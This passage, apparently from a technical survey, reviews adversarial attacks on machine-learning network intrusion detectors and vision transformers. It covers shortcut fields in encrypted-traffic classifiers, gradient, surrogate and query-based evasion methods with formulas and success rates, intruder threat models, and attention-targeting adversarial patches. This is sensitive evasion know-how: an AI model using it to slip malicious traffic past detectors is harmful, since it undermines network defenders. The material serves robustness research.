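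Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) looked for both in *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*. They tested YaTC, whose encoder resembles a ViT, and ET-BERT, a transformer that processes packet bytes as if they were text. The models had to identify which of ten websites encrypted traffic belonged to, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10. The researchers ran 348 experiments on two datasets, each time hiding or randomising certain fields and retraining the model on the altered data. Retraining allowed the models to use whatever information remained, so a drop in accuracy indicates missing information. Without retraining, a drop might only mean that the inputs were unfamiliar.

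With their original data preparation, ET-BERT and YaTC had average accuracies of 0.91 and 0.93. When the researchers randomised the fields they suspected of enabling shortcuts, the averages fell to 0.59 and 0.68. YaTC's preparation already hides addresses and ports, so most of its drop in accuracy presumably came from other fields.

The remaining experiments used a common preparation with twelve input formats, from single packets to whole sessions. With nothing hidden, the averages were 0.96 for ET-BERT and 0.90 for YaTC. Randomising only the hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports cut them to 0.51 and 0.62. To separate headers from content, Wickramasinghe and colleagues used the six formats that do not always start at the beginning of a connection, where some content is unencrypted:

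| What remained in the data | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything except addresses and ports | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Headers without addresses and ports; all payload set to zero and padded to one length | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Encrypted payload only; all headers and other readable content set to zero | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| The same, with every encrypted byte set to 255 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| The same, with every encrypted byte random | 0.12 | 0.30 |

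The last two rows explain YaTC's score of 0.30. Overwriting the encrypted bytes, which preserved only their number, did not lower its score. The score even rose when all the bytes were identical, probably because the payload's length then stood out more. YaTC therefore used nothing about the encrypted content except its length, while ET-BERT stayed close to guessing. Good encryption should produce this result. The drops from 0.91 to 0.12 and from 0.93 to 0.30 are not strict before-and-after comparisons because the data preparation differed.

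Some of the header fields work as shortcuts because of how connections begin. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a random value. Packets in one connection therefore have sequence numbers with the same leading digits. If some of those packets are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can match them by these digits and reuse the label, which fails on any new connection. Randomising sequence numbers and similar fields lowered ET-BERT's score from 0.63 to 0.57 and YaTC's from 0.60 to 0.55. The server name that a browser often sends unencrypted may be another shortcut, because dataset makers often use it to assign labels. Hiding it lowered YaTC's score by 0.06 and ET-BERT's by only 0.01, since the input formats often cut it off anyway.

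Old datasets add to the problem. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 94.7% of the sessions in USTC-TFC2016, a common benchmark of malware and benign traffic, were not encrypted. A model that seems to recognise encrypted malware on such data may be using readable text.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. A paper at the 2025 SIGCOMM networking conference is titled *The Sweet Danger of Sugar: Debunking Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification*. *ProtoTab* (2026) reports that in recent reassessments, accuracy on modern encrypted traffic fell by more than 20 percentage points once researchers controlled for identifying fields, session-specific fields and leakage between training and test packets.

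None of this proves that intrusion detectors depend on shortcuts to the same degree. Recognising websites is a different task, and headers often contain real evidence of an attack. A port scan, for example, shows in the ports and the missing replies. Payload may also be more useful for recognising malware than websites. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) finds that most of the useful information in weakly encrypted malware traffic is in the bytes, because the same code generates similar traffic each time, while for strongly encrypted websites it is mainly in the sequence of packets. Even with the server name removed, one method compared in that paper recognised websites with about 85% accuracy on CipherSpectrum, one of the two datasets that Wickramasinghe and colleagues used. A model can therefore be accurate without obvious shortcuts, but a benchmark score alone cannot show whether it used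 them.

### Later years and unfamiliar conditions

A random split puts traffic from the same hours, machines and attack runs into both the training and test sets. A time-ordered split uses earlier traffic for training and later traffic for testing, which is closer to how a detector is used in practice.

In *Evaluating Lightweight Transformers for Network Intrusion Detection under Temporal Drift*, Jardim Neto and Marcondes (2026) used both kinds. They compared a small transformer, which reads 16 consecutive flow records, with three other types of model. On a random split of CICIoT2023, one of the two datasets used for DDoSViT, all four had an F1 score above 0.98 for attacks. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect.) But 97.7% of the flows in that dataset are attacks, so a program that flagged every flow would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.977 and an F1 score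 of 0.988.

The time-ordered test used MAWIFlow, a dataset with one snapshot per year, from 2007 to 2024, of traffic on a trans-Pacific link. Each model was trained on past years and tested on future ones. The transformer's summary F1 score was 0.57, compared with 0.44 for a network that combines convolution with step-by-step processing, 0.38 for a set of decision trees and 0.28 for a simple neural network. The transformer came first in all five repetitions, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

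The gap between 0.98 and 0.57 can't be attributed to time alone, because the datasets differ. The share of anomalous flows in MAWIFlow also varies from 2.1% in 2017 to 86.3% in 2023, and F1 depends on that share even if a model's recall and false positive rate stay the same. The experiment still shows that a near-perfect score on a random split does not guarantee good performance on next year's traffic.

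Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *UniAlign*. They tested two models, one of them a transformer, on conditions missing from the training data. Both models read raw bytes together with packet sizes and timing. When they held out one day of CICIDS2017 at a time, each with its own dominant attacks, average accuracy was 0.96 for the transformer and 0.93 for the other model. However, they had mixed a little of the next day's attack traffic into each day, because the task was otherwise too hard. Accuracy was lower for recognising websites, averaging only 0.68 to 0.69 when the test traffic used an encryption method absent from training, even though the websites were the same. Detecting attacks may generalise better than recognising websites because floods and scans differ from normal traffic in volume and connection patterns, which do not depend on the encryption method.

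### Fields that a sender can change for free

Shortcuts are a problem in most uses of machine learning because they stop working when conditions change, and in security an intruder can change the conditions on purpose.

Suppose all the attack traffic in a benchmark came from Linux machines, which normally start a packet's time-to-live field at 64, and all the benign traffic came from Windows machines, which normally start it at 128. A model could separate the two classes almost perfectly with that one byte. An intruder could then evade the detector by starting the field at 128, and a port scan would still reach the target and find the same open ports. The operator may not know that the detector relies on this rule, because the model learned it from the data and nobody wrote it down as they would a signature.

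The usual tests can also miss such an evasion. In a byte image, changing a byte from 64 to 128 shifts its pixel by 64 levels, a quarter of the range. A study with a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8 levels, would not cover this change, although the intruder loses nothing by making it.

Several of the fields that Wickramasinghe and colleagues randomised are similarly easy to alter. A sender can usually pick any free source port, start its sequence numbers anywhere and leave out the optional TCP timestamps without affecting the attack. Other features are hard to change without weakening the attack. A scan that contacts fewer ports reveals less, and a flood with fewer packets does less damage. If a detector relies on these features, the intruder has to weaken the attack to hide it. Two detectors with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to evade.

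If developers trained a detector on a public benchmark, intruders might find its shortcuts without access to the detector, by downloading the same data and checking which incidental fields separate the classes. Models trained on the same data may well share shortcuts, which would help attacks transfer between them. The experiments on ET-BERT and YaTC do not test this directly, since they measured which fields the models needed to recognise websites and did not try to evade a detector.

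Wickramasinghe and colleagues recommend removing addresses, ports and session-specific fields before training. An intruder gains nothing by changing a field that the model never receives. But some of these fields contain evidence of attacks, such as the destination ports that reveal a scan.

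## How an attacker computes a perturbation

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can compute a perturbation with the same gradient methods used to train the detector. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss such as the cross-entropy, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise that loss. An attacker without a copy has to work on a substitute model or infer from the detector's responses which changes to the image would help.

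### One step along the gradient

Let *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) be the loss of a model with weights *θ* on an image *x* whose correct label is *y*. The gradient *g* = ∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) has one entry for each input value, and the entry *gᵢ* gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation *δ*, the loss is approximately linear:

*J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ≈ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + …

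The budget limits each *δᵢ* to between −*ε* and *ε*, and no term affects any other. The attacker therefore makes every term as large as possible by adding *ε* where *gᵢ* is positive and subtracting it where *gᵢ* is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

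Suppose an image has three pixels with gradient entries 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and *ε* is 0.03. The method changes the pixels by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, and the loss rises by about 0.03 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.078. Even the third pixel moves by the full 0.03, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and the move still adds a little to the loss. If any pixel value leaves the range from 0 to 1, the attacker sets it to the nearer limit.

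Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, in which tiny changes to many inputs add up. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images produced by the method, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The method needs the image, its correct label and one gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that computing this gradient requires full knowledge of the model's structure and weights. The attacker doesn't need the training data or any response from the detector in use. An attacker on a network also needs the rule that converts traffic into images.

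For a detector with many attack classes, raising the loss may only replace one attack label with another. The attacker can avoid this by lowering the loss for the label "benign" instead:

*x*′ = *x* − *ε* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, benign))

### Many small steps

The linear approximation is accurate only near the original image. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes defences that leave the loss sharply curved near the training examples, which makes the approximation meaningless there. A single step may then fail even though an adversarial example exists within the budget.

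Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues proposed, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + *α* sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

Here *x*ᵗ is the image after *t* steps and *α* is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With *ε* = 0.03 and *α* = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three upward steps. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the pixel's value starts moving in the opposite direction, which a single large step could not achieve.

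The attack needs the same knowledge as the fast gradient sign method, but it computes a gradient at every step rather than just once. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard attack for testing defences, and attributes its greater strength over the fast gradient sign method to the repeated steps and to random starting points within the budget. If the attack finds no successful perturbation, a better search might still find one.

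An attacker can change the loss, for instance to target a ViT's self-attention as well as its verdict, and can make the projection enforce more than the budget. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) uses a projection that also enforces the constraints that make an input valid in its domain. For a traffic image, that could mean returning a one-hot pixel to pure black or white after every step, although a valid image doesn't guarantee a valid packet.

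### How enlarging an image exaggerates an attack

Small changes add up more when there are more inputs, and a ViT built for photographs has a great many. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Consider a simple detector that multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and calls the traffic malicious if the total, or score, is positive. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* gives the most that any perturbation can shift such a score:

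largest shift = *ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

The sign step reaches this limit. If every weight has size 0.001 and *ε* is 0.01, the largest shift is 0.01 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 1.5. Under the usual formula for turning a score into a probability, a score of 1.0 means a 73% probability that the flow is malicious. The attack would lower the score to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the detector would label the flow benign.

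Now suppose that the image began as 78 flow features, and that software enlarged it by copying each feature into a block of about 1,930 input values. Changing a feature moves its whole block by the same amount. The attacker can no longer raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights in the same block, so most of the effects cancel:

largest shift = *ε* × (|sum of weights in block 1| + |sum of weights in block 2| + …)

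If the signs of the weights are random, a sum of 1,930 weights of size 0.001 is typically about 0.035 instead of 1.93. Over 78 blocks, the largest shift is about 0.01 × 78 × 0.035, or 0.03. The probability then falls from 73.1% to about 72.5%, and the detector still raises an alarm.

| What changes, with *ε* = 0.01 | Shift in the score |
|---|---:|
| All 150,528 pixel values, independently | 1.5 |
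| 78 features, weights in each block all of one sign | 1.5 |
| 78 features, weights with random signs | 0.03 |
| Pixel attack averaged back into 78 features, random signs | 0.0008 |

The last row shows the result when an attacker computes a pixel attack and then tries to recover features from it. Nearly half the values in each block rise and the rest fall, so the average barely changes. It is better to sum the gradient over each block and then take the sign of the sum, which gives the attack on the features themselves.

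Real models probably fall between the extremes. In a linear model trained only on such images, all the inputs in a block are always equal, so each training step changes their weights by the same amount and the weights tend to agree. A ViT that has already learned from photographs starts with weights that respond to edges and textures, and many of these weights cancel over a uniform block. The shift also depends on the amount of copying. The enlargement in HiViT-IDS amounts to only about 28 copies of each value, and with random signs and simple copying, the same calculation gives a shift of about 0.23.

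A pixel attack can make every change to the image that altering the features can produce, and many that it cannot. At a given budget, a pixel attack may therefore overstate what a sender could do, but it never understates it. A published success rate for pixel attacks on enlarged images is weak evidence about intruders unless the researchers allowed only changes that the features can produce.

### Attacks computed on a surrogate

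Both gradient methods also work on a surrogate, but the result then has to transfer to the real detector. Transfer is possible partly because adversarial examples are not isolated points. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) explains that they fill continuous regions along the direction of the sign step, so two models with roughly similar boundaries can make the same mistakes.

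Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, tested attackers who received no feedback from the target. Their surrogate combined neural networks with decision trees, and the attack gave more weight to whichever model was hardest to fool. Because decision trees have no usable gradient, the researchers estimated one by comparing the surrogate's outputs at random nearby points. They altered only features that were both important to the surrogate's predictions and sensitive to small changes, and they kept related features consistent with one another.

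The attack succeeded about 70% of the time on average, against about 46% for the best of five earlier methods. It needed the combined surrogate. With a simple neural network as the surrogate, only 0.64% and 3.40% of attacks on two sets of traffic transferred to XGBoost, a decision-tree model, compared with about half for other neural networks. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi found a similar difference in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*. Their attacks used gradients from a surrogate network and badly degraded another network of the same type, but hardly affected a random forest, which is also made of decision trees. A ViT is a neural network, so it may be more vulnerable than a tree model to attacks built with such surrogates, but neither experiment included one.

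Zhang, Han and colleagues also suggest that attacks transfer between models because the models rely on the same fragile features, which fits what is known about shortcuts in benchmark data. Attacks transferred better when two models' fragile features overlapped more. In one comparison, the success rate was 35% at an overlap of 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 92% at 0.5. One such feature was the total time between packets sent in the forward direction. When the researchers divided its range into 14 intervals, all the malicious flows fell into one, while benign flows appeared in every interval. A small change in timing could therefore move an attack into a range where the training data contained only benign traffic.

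The most striking results come from a laboratory network of 12 servers, where the attacker knew 10% of the dataset and half of the features:

| Attack | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Botnet | 92% | 12% |
| Password guessing | 95% | 5% |
| Port scan | 97% | 13% |
| Denial of service | 98% | 16% |

The servers produced real traffic, but the attack altered the features extracted from it rather than the packets, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The table therefore doesn't show that a working port scan could escape detection.

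Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They attacked six detectors for the CAN bus, the network that connects the electronic units inside a car. In the white-box case, the attacker had the detector. In the grey-box case, the attacker had the detector's training data and used it to train a surrogate detector of a different design. In the black-box case, the attacker trained the surrogate on separate data. The table gives the average loss of recall, in percentage points, over two datasets.

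| Method | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated sign steps of shrinking size | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Repeated steps along the gradient itself | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool, which steps just past the estimated boundary | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The attacks depended heavily on access to the model but hardly at all on access to its exact training data. Keeping the training data secret may therefore protect a detector less than keeping the model secret. However, the black-box attacker was fairly well informed, because the surrogate's data came from another part of the same recordings. DeepFool outperformed the other methods partly because it made larger changes, which averaged 0.17 of a signal's range in the white-box case, compared with 0.02 for the shrinking steps.

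Some perturbations made the attack easier to detect. The simplest detector looked at one message at a time and caught none of the injected copies of earlier messages, because each was identical to a legitimate one. Altering the copies made them unusual, and the detector's recall rose from zero to as much as 7%. In other cases the attack evaded detection by returning the forged signal almost to its normal value, which Longari and colleagues describe as nearly the same as carrying out no attack.

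### Attacks that use the detector's answers

If a detector returns a score *F*(*x*), an attacker can estimate its gradient by changing one input value at a time by a small amount *h* and dividing the change in the score by *h*. For an image with 150,528 values this takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original. For 78 features it takes 79, so an attacker who knows the features saves a great deal of effort. Another option is to move all the values at once, in *q* random directions *u*₁ to *u*_q, and average the results:

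estimated gradient = (1/*qh*) × the sum over *k* of [*F*(*x* + *huₖ*) − *F*(*x*)] *uₖ*

More directions give a better estimate but cost more queries.

When the attacker sees only a malicious or benign verdict, most small changes have no visible effect. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with a change large enough to get a benign verdict, then shrink it while checking that the verdict stays benign.

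Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tested five attacks of this kind in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, using a framework called TIKI-TAKA. They trained three neural networks on 65 flow features from the public dataset CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each network had an accuracy of 98.7% and a recall of about 95% when it only had to separate malicious from benign flows. The attacker could change 22 features, mostly related to timing, by at most 20% each, and saw only the network's verdict. The table shows averages over the three networks for 50,000 malicious flows.

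| Attack | How it searches | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pointwise | Adds noise until the verdict changes, then restores values one by one | 30.9% | 357 |
| Opt-Attack | Looks for the direction in which the smallest change is enough | 26.1% | 9,496 |
| Boundary | Starts with a large change and shrinks it at random | 30.2% | 29,793 |
| HopSkipJump | Estimates the gradient's direction at the boundary between verdicts | 30.5% | 54,093 |
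| NES | Estimates the gradient from random nearby points | 16.7% | 94,905 |

Three methods succeeded about equally often, but one needed roughly 150 times as many queries as another. The success rate of a query attack is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries.

The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of traffic. Almost no flows from the DoS Hulk flood escaped detection. For a slower denial-of-service attack, SlowHTTPTest, most methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against the simplest network but never against the convolutional one. About 56% of "infiltration" flows escaped detection. However, when the same types of network had to name each kind of attack, they labelled 91% to 97% of unmodified infiltration flows benign, so success on these flows is due more to weak detection than to the strength of the attack.

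Four of the five methods were somewhat less successful against the networks that identified the type of attack, probably because the attacker had to reach the benign class, not just leave the original one. HopSkipJump's average success rate, for example, fell from 30.5% to 23.7%.

As in the surrogate experiments, the attacks changed flow records directly. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras chose features they expected an attacker could change without altering what the traffic does, and counted inconsistent results as failures. But some of the 22 features describe the pauses between replies that the attacker does not send.

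### What a real intruder could know

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues assess how plausible such attackers are. They assume an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network, and consider five things the intruder might have: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to alter either traffic or features. They regard full knowledge of the model as unlikely, because the model runs on one of the organisation's best-protected machines. An intruder who had taken over that machine would have simpler ways to avoid detection than computing a perturbation.

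Research has often assumed that the attacker has extensive knowledge of the model or access to it. A survey of work up to March 2021 lists 35 evasion scenarios. The attacker knew the model completely in 17 of them and had unlimited queries in seven. The attack changed the network traffic itself in only five.

An intruder usually can't see the detector's verdicts, because alerts go to the security team. Apruzzese and colleagues identify exceptions. An intruder could break into the detector's logs or console, though they consider this unlikely. If the system blocks malicious traffic automatically, the intruder can check which messages reach an outside machine, but must know that the detector is responsible for the blocking. TIKI-TAKA relies on this kind of feedback and treats a reply, or the lack of one, as the verdict. On a real network, congestion or an ordinary firewall rule can also prevent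 a reply, and if the detector only raises alerts, a reply arrives whatever the verdict was.

The remaining exception is a commercial product that the intruder can buy and test in private, with unlimited queries that the victim can't see. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, where every user has a copy of the model. Researchers tested web pages on their own copy to work out what type of model it was and which features mattered most, and lowered one page's malicious score from 0.99 to 0.45. This would be harder with a network detector, because the intruder would have to know which product the victim uses and imitate the victim's configuration and traffic.

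Because every query risks discovery, Apruzzese and colleagues expect a careful intruder to send few queries and spread them over days or weeks. At one query every ten minutes, the Pointwise attack's 357 queries would take two and a half days, and the Boundary attack's 29,793 would take almost seven months. These figures are for disguising a single flow, although an intruder might reuse the disguise on similar flows. Some query attacks need fewer queries. In a 2019 experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program that learned by trial and error added redundant data to packets and evaded botnet detectors almost 80% of the time after only dozens of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues think so few queries would probably not prompt a manual investigation.

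The surrogate is likely to share some of the target's features. Detectors draw on the same packets and often use similar statistics, so Apruzzese and colleagues consider it realistic for an expert to guess some of the features, but hard to know all of them. Zhang, Han and colleagues tested attacks with partial knowledge on five detectors. Success rates ranged from 47% to 78% when the attacker knew 20% of the features, and from 57% to almost 100% when the attacker knew 40%. They also report success rates of at least 90% with only 1% of the training data, but in that test the surrogate was the same type of model as the target, which makes transfer much easier.

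In image-based detectors, a perturbation consists of changes to particular pixels, so it transfers directly only if both models arrange traffic in the same way. These experiments did not test that requirement. If the surrogate reads a 9 × 9 greyscale image of flow statistics and the target reads packet bytes, the perturbation has the wrong shape. The attacker would first have to turn it into altered traffic, which the target would then convert by its own rule. Two detectors that use the same features may still order, scale or colour them differently. An experiment that transfers adversarial images between models with the same preprocessing therefore assumes that the attacker knows the encoding, even if the attack is described as black-box.

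Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who has no access to the model, its training data or its outputs, but knows some of the features it uses and can alter real traffic. In a 2019 experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that matches this description, changes to the payloads of malicious packets lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

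## Attention, patches and the comparison with convolutional networks

Each output of a convolutional layer depends on a small window of its input, often 3 × 3 pixels. With windows of that size, a changed pixel affects positions up to one pixel away after the first layer and two after the second. Most convolutional networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes the effect spread faster. In a ViT, self-attention links every token to every other, so a change to one image patch can affect all the tokens within a single layer. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about whether this makes ViTs easier to fool than convolutional networks, and almost all of their evidence comes from photographs.

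### How one token can dominate

A common ViT cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 image patches of 16 × 16 pixels. With the class token, that makes 197 tokens. If all the scores in a row are equal, the softmax gives each token a weight of 1/197, or 0.5%. Suppose an attacker changes one image patch so that its score rises by 6. Its weight becomes

exp(6) / (exp(6) + 196) = 403.4 / 599.4 = 0.67

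Two-thirds of the weight in that row now falls on the image patch that the attacker controls, and the other 196 tokens share the remaining 33%, or 0.17% each. The token keeps its own earlier contents because the model adds *Z* back in after self-attention. But if the same thing happens in many rows, heads and blocks, the class token receives little information from the rest of the image.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* how one image patch can raise its attention score for almost every query at once. A score is high when a query and a key point in similar directions. In trained models, they found that the queries form one cluster and the keys another, with a wide gap between them. If an attacker moves one key across the gap, it becomes the best match for nearly all the queries.

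In tests with artificial tokens, the attacker needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when tokens had more entries, and when the average input was further from zero. Training tends to produce large weights. In the first layer, the combined query and key matrices could stretch an input by a factor of at most about 0.8 before training, compared with 61 in one trained ViT and 175 in another.

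Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. When a softmax weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the scores barely moves it. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. An attack that follows the cross-entropy alone therefore mostly changes what a token contributes, and does little to change how much weight it gets. Their own attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that acts on the scores before the softmax:

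attention term = (1/*n*) × (the target key's score with query 1 + … + its score with query *n*)

The attack computes this for every head and layer and combines the results with a formula that gives more weight to a large effect on a few heads than to a small effect on all of them. A variant counts only the class token's query.

### Adversarial patches on photographs

An adversarial patch is a small region that the attacker can alter without the usual perturbation budget. One that exactly covers a single image patch takes up 0.5% of a 224 × 224 photograph. Lovisotto and colleagues put one this size in the top left corner of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table shows how many photographs each model still classified correctly. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and DeiT is a ViT trained with heavy data augmentation (random alterations to the training images).

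| Model | Unaltered | Adversarial patch, cross-entropy only | Adversarial patch, with class-token term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 × 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The cross-entropy term alone caused most of the drop in accuracy. The attention term had a larger effect with a weaker version of the search, where it cut ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. A standard attack can therefore be enough to defeat a ViT, but a model that withstands one may still fail against an attack on its attention.

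Placing the adversarial patch in a corner probably makes ResNet-50 look more robust than it is. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the centre could have a larger effect on a convolutional network. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that attacks on ResNets worked best near the centre, even when the main object was in a corner. Position made little difference to attacks on ViTs.

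*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses attention to choose which patch to attack. It first runs the unaltered photograph through the model and adds up the attention that each token receives in the fifth layer. It picks the image patch with the highest total, then changes the pixels there over 250 steps to raise both the cross-entropy and the attention that the token receives. These two aims can conflict, so at each step the attack removes any part of the attention gradient that would lower the cross-entropy. DeiT-B's accuracy under attack was 63.5% with the two losses simply added, 22.1% with only the cross-entropy, and 19.0% with the correction.

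Fu and colleagues also limited how many pixels the attack could change and by how much. The table shows the remaining accuracy for DeiT-S, a smaller ViT, and for ResNet-50, which is similar in size.

| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One image patch, up to 8 of 256 levels per value | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One image patch, up to 128 levels per value | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One image patch, no limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
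| 0.05% of all pixels, in one image patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.5% of all pixels, in one image patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 0.5% of all pixels, anywhere | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The ViT did better when the changes were weak, few or scattered, and worse when they were strong and concentrated in one image patch. A ranking of models under one kind of attack can therefore reverse under another.

Training may explain part of this pattern, because Fu and colleagues used the models' official versions, which came from different training procedures. Gu and colleagues trained ResNets with the same procedure as DeiT, and their smaller ViT was weaker than the matching ResNet even when each pixel value could change by only about 8 levels. The attack fooled the ViT on 11.2% of photographs and the ResNet on 2.9%. With no limit on the change, an adversarial patch over one image patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of photographs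 and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. Attacking four image patches raised the rates to 100% and 87.2%.

By contrast, when Gu and colleagues applied random noise, blur and similar corruptions to 96 of the 196 image patches, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the photographs, compared with 18.2% for ResNet-50. Self-attention can give damaged regions little weight, but an attacker can exploit the same flexibility to direct weight to a chosen region.

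### Alignment with the grid of image patches

An adversarial patch that straddles the borders between image patches controls none of them completely. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of alignment by moving finished adversarial patches. On DeiT-small, the fooling rate was about 0.3% after a shift of one pixel and about 8% after a shift of exactly 16 pixels, which lined the adversarial patch up with the next image patch. On the smaller DeiT-tiny, the rates were about 2.5% and 29%. Aligned patches worked much better, but they still lost most of their original effect.

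They then computed new adversarial patches for random positions, so the attack could account for the misalignment. The fooling rate for DeiT-small fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. Alignment therefore helps the attacker but is not required, provided the attacker knows the patch's final position.

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) removed that condition too. A small neural network was trained to generate a pattern that would make the victim model choose a particular wrong class when pasted at random positions on many photographs. The pattern has to work on photographs it was not computed for, which is much harder than fooling a model on one known photograph and requires a larger pattern. Against one ViT with 16 × 16 image patches, the attack succeeded 6.7% of the time at 48 × 48 pixels, 69.6% at 64 × 64 and 97.1% at 80 × 80.

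Geometry may account for some of that rise. A 48 × 48 pixel square misaligned with the grid in both directions completely covers only four patches, while an 80 × 80 square covers 16. But the larger square also hides more of the photograph, 12.8% compared with 4.6%.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested adversarial patches with simulated fabric creases on four ViTs that classified images by whether they showed a person. The attacks made the models miss people in 40.04%, 65.17%, 66.40% and 99.97% of the images that contained them. All four models used 16 × 16 patches and the same basic design, so architecture alone cannot explain the differences. The lowest rate was for a model pre-trained on the larger of two labelled ImageNet collections, and the highest was for DINO, which was pre-trained on unlabelled images. Cools and colleagues conclude that the amount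 and method of pre-training strongly influence resilience.

That conclusion is tentative because there was only one model per method. The number of steps per attack also varied, from 3,024 to 5,328, and the model with the lowest success rate had the fewest. In the tests, the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, enough to hide much of a person, and Cools and colleagues left a comparison with random noise to future work. The success rate also counts people whom a model would have missed anyway, and DINOv3, one of the four models, found only 68.6% of people in an earlier test without any attack. Cools and colleagues describe their result as transfer from convolutional networks to ViTs, but they list separate training of the patches for each ViT. The study therefore shows mainly that the technique works on both families, and provides little evidence on whether a finished patch works on both.

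### The dispute over robustness

Most of the first comparisons found ViTs more robust than convolutional networks. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) reported this result in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, after attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs with several methods. A common explanation was that convolutional networks rely more on fine local detail, which small perturbations easily disturb, while ViTs use the whole image.

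Stronger attacks removed much of that advantage. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker full access to the models and a perturbation limit of 0.062 on ImageNet. After a single gradient-sign step, one large ViT still classified 27.9% of photographs correctly, compared with 11.8% for ResNet-50 and 60.9% for a much larger convolutional network. Projected gradient descent, which takes many such steps, reduced all three to 0%.

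In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair. Some, for example, compared a ViT of 86 million parameters with a ResNet of 25 million, and the training procedures also differed. They instead compared a ViT and a ResNet of similar size and accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 0.001, the ViT's accuracy was 22.1% and the ResNet's was 17.8%. With a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, both fell to zero.

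Bai and colleagues then used adversarial training on both models, which raised accuracy at the larger budget to 35.50% for the ViT and 26.41% for the ResNet. The remaining gap came from the activation function, not from attention. ResNets normally use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp corner, while ViTs use GELU, a similar but smooth function. When the researchers put GELU into the ResNet, its accuracy rose to 35.51%, almost the same as the ViT's.

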